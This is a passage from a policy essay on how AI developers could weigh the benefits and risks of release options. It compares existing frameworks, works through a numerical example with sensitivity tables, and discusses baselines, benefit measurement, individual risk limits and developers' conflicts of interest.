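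Lawmakers could require this comparison without letting benefits excuse a risk above the limit. The European Code would need one more item under the reasons for proceeding, in which the developer would list the options that passed the acceptance test and explain its choice. The AI Office wouldn't need to verify every estimate of benefits, but it could ask why the developer rejected a safer option with nearly the same benefits.

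## What the analyses share, where they differ, and a worked example

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.AI have each published parts of a benefit-risk analysis, but none appears to have published a side-by-side comparison of the estimated benefits and harms of several release options. The table lists what the main cases include.

| Case | Unit assessed | Benefits counted | Harms counted | Baseline | Weighing rule | Decider | Outside check |
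|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle's form | One dataset | Likely uses | Harm to individuals, the city, fairness and trust | None | Scoring grid, with written exceptions | City officials | None built in |
| FDA on IDx-DR | One device with one use | Early detection | False results, poor photographs | Existing care, without figures | Reviewers' judgement | FDA | The FDA is independent of the maker |
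| OpenAI's GPT-2 | One model in four sizes | Uses already seen | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Versions already public | Judgement before each step | OpenAI | Research partners |
| NTIA's review | Open-weight models as a class | Access, research, competition | Danger to safety, society and geopolitics | Models without public weights | None | No release to decide | Public comments |
| Z.AI and Concordia AI's framework | One model and its altered versions | Openness, research, adoption, spread of power | Misuse and accidents | Existing tools and models | Risk zones, then judgement | The developer | Audit advised for the strongest models |
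| Meta | One model | Expected benefits, in the plan | Catastrophic risks | A world without frontier AI | Risk limit | Chief AI Officer | No outside approval |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | One model | Help to defenders, when choosing who gets access | Severe harm of three kinds | Tools of 2021 for biology and chemistry | Safeguards must be sufficient | OpenAI's leadership | Outside tests, no veto |
| Google DeepMind | One model | None in the described steps | Severe risks | Unclear | Approved safety case | Internal body | No outside approval |
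| Anthropic's Risk Reports | The whole company | Beneficial uses, safety practices, information | Catastrophic risks | The rest of the AI industry, for benefits | Judgement in prose | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Review in some cases |
| Claude Fable and Mythos | One model at two levels of access | Repaired flaws, general usefulness | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Mostly unstated | Judgement for each ability and group of users | Anthropic | Outside tests, government consultation |
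| EU Code of Practice | One model | None in the acceptance test | Four named risks and any others found | Sometimes a safe older model | The developer's own risk criteria | The developer | AI Office, usually after launch |
| California and New York | One model | None required | Catastrophic risks | Public information from sources other than AI models | The developer's own framework | The developer | State enforcement |

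The most explicit weighing rules apply to the smallest harms. Seattle could write a grid for permits and fire calls, while the companies that deal with possible mass-casualty weapons use risk limits or prose. This is understandable because nobody can measure the larger harms, but it makes the reasoning hardest to follow for the most important decisions.

The result also depends on the unit assessed. In Anthropic's company-wide reports, a very useful model can offset a harmful one. That wasn't possible in its decisions on Fable and Mythos, because each ability had to pass separately for each group of users.

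### The parts of a complete appendix

Most of the parts of a good analysis already exist in some form, though in different documents. A developer could combine them in an appendix to a system card:

| Part | What the developer would write | Closest existing version |
|---|---|---|
| Release options | Each option it considered, including no release | The release channels in Z.AI and Concordia AI's framework |
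| Baseline | What people can already use, on a stated date | OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 |
| Benefits | How large they are, what the evidence is and who receives them | The FDA's account of IDx-DR |
| Harms | The likelihood and severity of each, including ordinary harms | Seattle's form |
| Safeguards | How much risk each one removes, and how much useful work it blocks | Seattle's list of fourteen safeguards |
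| Uncertainty | A range for each estimate, and the assumptions that matter most | The last of Kapoor and colleagues' six steps |
| Determination | The chosen option, and why it beats the next best | The FDA's decision on IDx-DR |
| Dissent | Objections from staff and reviewers, with replies | Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Conditions for reversal | What would make the developer restrict or withdraw the model | The European Code's rule on when a justification lapses |

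Existing guidance supports several of these. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, tells companies that when reducing a harm also reduces a benefit, they should record the trade-off and their reasons in the release documentation.

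The uncertainty and reversal parts depend on the release option. Tse and colleagues point out that estimates of residual risk are less certain for open weights than for a hosted model, because nobody knows how well the safety training will survive further training by others. They want developers to report this wider uncertainty. After an open-weight release, only others can take measures, such as hosting platforms removing copies, so the developer's conditions for reversal have to apply before publication.

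### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model that is useful for programming, medicine and computer security, but could also help someone cause a catastrophe. The developer measures benefits and harms in arbitrary units per year, and estimates that a catastrophe would do 100,000 units of harm. Withholding the model is the baseline, with a value of zero.

| Release option | Benefit | Ordinary harm | Chance of catastrophe | Expected catastrophic harm | Net value |
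|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted access | 30 | 1 | 0.00002 | 2 | 27 |
| Hosted service | 100 | 10 | 0.0002 | 20 | 70 |
| Open weights | 120 | 15 | 0.001 | 100 | 5 |

Hosting is the best option. Publishing the weights would add 20 units of benefit but 85 units of expected harm, 80 of them from the higher chance of catastrophe. If the developer counted only ordinary harms, publishing would have a net benefit of 105 units, compared with 90 for hosting. The case against open weights therefore depends on the difference between a one in 5,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, which no available test can measure.

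The next table shows how the net values change under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Withhold | Vetted access | Hosted service | Open weights | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 0 | 27 | 70 | 5 | Hosted service |
| Catastrophe 10 times as likely | 0 | 9 | −110 | −895 | Vetted access |
| Catastrophe 20 times as likely | 0 | −11 | −310 | −1,895 | Withhold |
| All harms cut by 90% | 0 | 29.7 | 97 | 108.5 | Open weights |
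| All harms and benefits cut by 90% | 0 | 2.7 | 7 | 0.5 | Hosted service |

Hosting is the best option if the true probabilities are between about 0.19 and 3.4 times the first estimates. Below that range, releasing open weights is best. Above it, vetted access is best up to about 14.5 times the first estimates, and beyond that the developer should withhold the model. Anthropic's published estimate for new biological weapons ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a factor of 400. A range that wide could include all four options in this example.

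Errors in the benefit estimates matter much less here. Even if open weights brought 180 units of benefit instead of 120, their net value would be 65, still less than that of hosting. A developer with limited time should therefore spend more of it estimating the chance of catastrophe than refining its estimate of the benefits.

The developer could also combine options by starting with vetted access and moving to hosting later. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this as a game between a defender and an adversary, in which giving the defender the new model first leaves the adversary one generation behind. Across the pairs of successive models studied, this was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulated runs, with the highest figure for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The result depended more on how much the new model improved on the old one than on the new model's overall capability.

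Over the first year in the worked example, three months of vetted access followed by hosting is better than immediate hosting only if defenders use the time to cut the later harm by nearly half. Over two years, a cut of about a fifth is enough. The head start also has to last the full three months, and a leak or a competitor's release could end it early.

### One baseline for both sides

In the fourth row of the table, the developer concludes that 90% of the harm would happen without its release, because comparable models already exist. This makes open weights look best. But if people could also get 90% of the benefits from those models, every net value shrinks to a tenth of its original size and hosting is again the best option.

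The discounts on harm and benefit can differ if the developer has evidence for the difference. With these figures, open weights are better than hosting if the share of the harm that is new is less than about 24% of the share of the benefit that is new. A model for speakers of a neglected language might meet this condition, because those speakers have no good alternative and attackers do. The discount can also vary by release option. If the existing models are all hosted services with safeguards, attackers can't get from them what they could get from downloadable weights, so a 90% discount on the harm from open weights would be too large.

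Developers often don't say what baseline they use to measure marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews their safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Two companies can therefore report the same marginal risk even if one's model is much more dangerous.

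Marginal risk looks especially small when several developers could each cause a catastrophe. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three hypothetical developers that each have an independent 80% chance of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if one developer stopped, so each could say that it adds only about three percentage points.

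Giving added risk as a percentage can also mislead, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends stating added risk as an absolute amount.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) measures a new model's benefit against a baseline, the lowest cost of solving a problem without it. The benefit is the amount by which the model reduces that cost. If an expert charges $50, the best existing model costs $2 and the new one costs $1.50, the gain is 50 cents. A comparison with the expert alone would give $48.50. The method suits tasks with a clear right answer, such as programming problems, better than tutoring or companionship.

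### Measuring the benefits of a general-purpose model

The 100 units of benefit from hosting would be hard to estimate for a real model, because it might help with thousands of different tasks, often for free. Economists have tried asking people what access is worth to them. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American users in July 2025 and March 2026. They offered each person one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month.

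They estimated from the share who accepted each sum that the average user in 2026 would want $124.50 a month. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the same measure, put it at $183 billion in July 2026.

These figures show that the benefits are large, but a developer needs to know how much one more model adds. The survey suggests that it may add little for most people. People who used several chatbots didn't value access significantly more than people who used one, and the value users placed on access didn't differ significantly between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the average user may find the tools largely interchangeable.

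A developer could adapt the method by asking users how much they would have to be paid to go back to its previous model for a month. It would need to release the new model to some users first, which is another reason to release in stages. The method would work better for a hosted service than for open weights, because the developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know who is using it.

The survey also shows that the benefits are uneven. The median user would have given up access for about $11, less than a tenth of the average, while 12% of people refused even $500. Those who refused may include programmers whose income depends on these tools and lonely people dependent on a chatbot that makes them worse off. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) criticizes measures of what people would pay or accept on similar grounds, because they treat preferences as valid even if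 a product has manipulated them.

The survey also leaves out benefits to people who don't use the model. If a scientist develops a drug with a chatbot's help, most of the benefit goes to patients, and the scientist's answer won't include it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out effects on scientific discovery, along with harms such as addiction and the loss of expertise. For science and security, a developer would do better to count outcomes, such as repaired flaws or working protein designs, and compare them with what the same people achieved with older tools.

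Company revenue is easier to measure than the value users get, but it is a worse measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues report that maritime regulators used revenue in setting limits on risk. The regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, using airlines' revenue as the benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. For chatbots, revenue would leave out most of the benefit. Consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for these tools in 2025, about an eighth of what access was worth to Americans alone.

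### Harms to people who do not benefit

Subtracting harms from benefits treats a loss to one person as cancelled by an equal gain to another. In the worked example, customers might receive all 100 units of benefit from the hosted service while strangers bear the 30 units of expected harm. The net value is 70 regardless of how the benefits and harms are distributed.

Other industries deal with this partly by limiting the risk to each person. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. American gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Such limits protect people who gain little from the activity, even if its total benefits are large.

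Such a rule could change the decision in the example. Suppose the catastrophe is a pandemic that would kill one person in a hundred. The hosted service has a 0.0002 chance of causing it each year, so it adds two in a million to each person's yearly risk of death, which is twice the limit. Vetted access adds 0.2 in a million, which is within the limit. The developer would have to choose vetted access and give up 43 units of net benefit.

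Those 43 units might include medical discoveries that would save more lives than the limit protects, so an individual limit can be too strict. But the limit would require a developer to explain why people who never agreed to the risk should accept it, while adding up all the benefits and harms would not.

Some risk managers also accept a new risk if they have reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much, a principle that Ziosi and colleagues describe as "globally at least equivalent". For AI this could be unfair. If a model helps banks repair their software and also helps criminals attack small hospitals, total losses from cyberattacks might fall while the hospitals are worse off. Listing who benefits separately from who is harmed would at least show this. The developer could then, for example, offer the hospitals free security scans or delay the release until they had better protection.

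### Judging very unlikely catastrophes

An estimate such as one in 5,000 covers only the catastrophes that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events in frontier AI, and proposes that analysts construct possible disasters systematically before estimating anything. This should make the list longer, though no one could know when it was complete. A developer should therefore assume its total is more likely to be too low than too high, at least if its individual estimates are unbiased.

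Expected harm also gives one huge disaster the same weight as many small accidents with the same total harm. Dutch nuclear regulation avoids this by lowering the permitted yearly probability faster than the number of deaths rises. Under the formula Koessler and colleagues quote, an accident that kills ten people may have a yearly probability of at most one in 100,000. For an accident that kills 100 times as many people, the limit is 10,000 times lower, at one in a billion.

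Regulators disagree about how strict to be, even in industries with decades of data. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, their limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. AI developers therefore have no agreed figure to copy.

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high stakes and deep uncertainty. One alternative they describe is to test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that does reasonably well in most of them. The first three rows of the sensitivity table can serve as such futures. At worst, vetted access falls 43 units short of the best option, withholding falls 70 short, hosting 310 and open weights 1,895. Vetted access is the safest choice by this measure, and the developer doesn't have to decide which future is most likely. But it still has to decide which futures are plausible, because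 hosting is the best option if it considers only the first.

Another response is to set a limit on risk. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk limits, such as a maximum probability of a given harm, from capability thresholds. A risk limit is better in principle, because a dangerous ability matters only if someone is likely to use it for harm, but a capability threshold is easier to test. They recommend using risk limits to set capability thresholds. A developer would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which abilities would raise the risk above that level, and then rely mostly on tests for those abilities. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues think they should inform decisions but not settle them.

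Regulators in other industries often say that benefits can't excuse a risk above the limit. Koessler and colleagues think this rule holds when someone applies a limit, but that whoever sets the limit should always consider the benefits. This answers much of the criticism of fixed limits, since a technology that could cure many diseases can have a looser limit than one that writes advertisements. A company that has just built a model still can't use the model's expected benefits to justify a risk above the limit.

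Suppose the developer in the example had set a limit of one in 2,000 for the yearly chance of catastrophe. On the first estimates, the limit excludes open weights, and the developer chooses hosting after weighing the remaining options. If the probabilities are ten times higher, the limit also excludes hosting and leaves vetted access. If they are twenty times higher, vetted access still passes the limit, but its expected harm exceeds its benefit, so the developer withholds the model. Applying the limit and weighing the options both depend on the same uncertain probabilities.

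Newer proposals try to make such limits more practical. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose categories of expected harm, with the response to each fixed in advance. *CENTRY* (2026) defines risk as expected harm and gives each component of an AI system a budget that limits how much risk it may contribute. It then updates the estimates as people observe the system in use. Updating should work well for fraud or bad advice, which happen often enough to provide data. It will help less with a catastrophe that has never happened, because a year without one is weak evidence that the yearly chance is below one in 5,000.

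### The developer's conflict of interest

Suppose the true probabilities in the example are ten times the first estimates, so that hosting does the public 110 units of net harm. A developer that earns a tenth of the benefits would still receive 10 units from hosting and only 3 from vetted access, and it could never compensate for a catastrophe that does 100,000 units of harm. If the developer believed the probabilities were a third of their true size, hosting would look best for everyone. An honest analyst could easily make a mistake that large, and the developer would have little reason to look for it.

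Koessler and colleagues expect companies to find almost any risk acceptable in hindsight, so it helps to set the limit before the model exists. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set it, since most of the possible victims are outside the company. In US aviation, for example, Ziosi and colleagues note that the regulator decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable, and aircraft makers have to meet its standard.

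However, a fixed limit gives the company a new reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, dividing an estimate among several people. For a biological attack, one person could estimate how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with getting the materials, and others how much it helps with producing, preparing and releasing the weapon. This makes it harder for any one of them to steer the result. But multiplying five estimates that are each 20% too low gives a result about two thirds too low, which is enough to change the decision in the example. At least some of the assessors should therefore come from outside the company.

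Outside reviewers also need to see the evidence and examine it carefully. For its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to test how closely reviewers read. The researchers replaced three of twelve probabilities with false figures and false explanations, then asked a cybersecurity expert to assess all twelve. A developer could do the same with its reviewers and publish how many errors they found.

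Reviewers should check the benefits too, because the company's own figures are likely to come from its most satisfied customers. Reviewers could ask a sample of hospitals or security teams what they achieved with the model and what they would have used without it.

None of this helps much if the company can ignore the reviewers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that when a model exceeds a risk limit, the company could be required to notify its board or a regulator, either of which might be able to veto the release. A regulator's veto would be the stronger check, because directors also have a duty to the company.

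Regulators have biases too. The public is more likely to blame an agency for a disaster it allowed than for a cure it delayed, so the agency may be too cautious. A government that wants its national companies to win may be too lenient. Regulators also lack some of the necessary information, because developers know most about what their models can do and how people use them. Governments know more about hostile groups and weaknesses in national defences. A sound estimate of catastrophic risk needs both kinds of knowledge, so the developer could draft the analysis and the government could add its knowledge of the threats. Someone outside the company should then make the final decision on any release whose worst effects would fall mainly on people who never chose to use the model.
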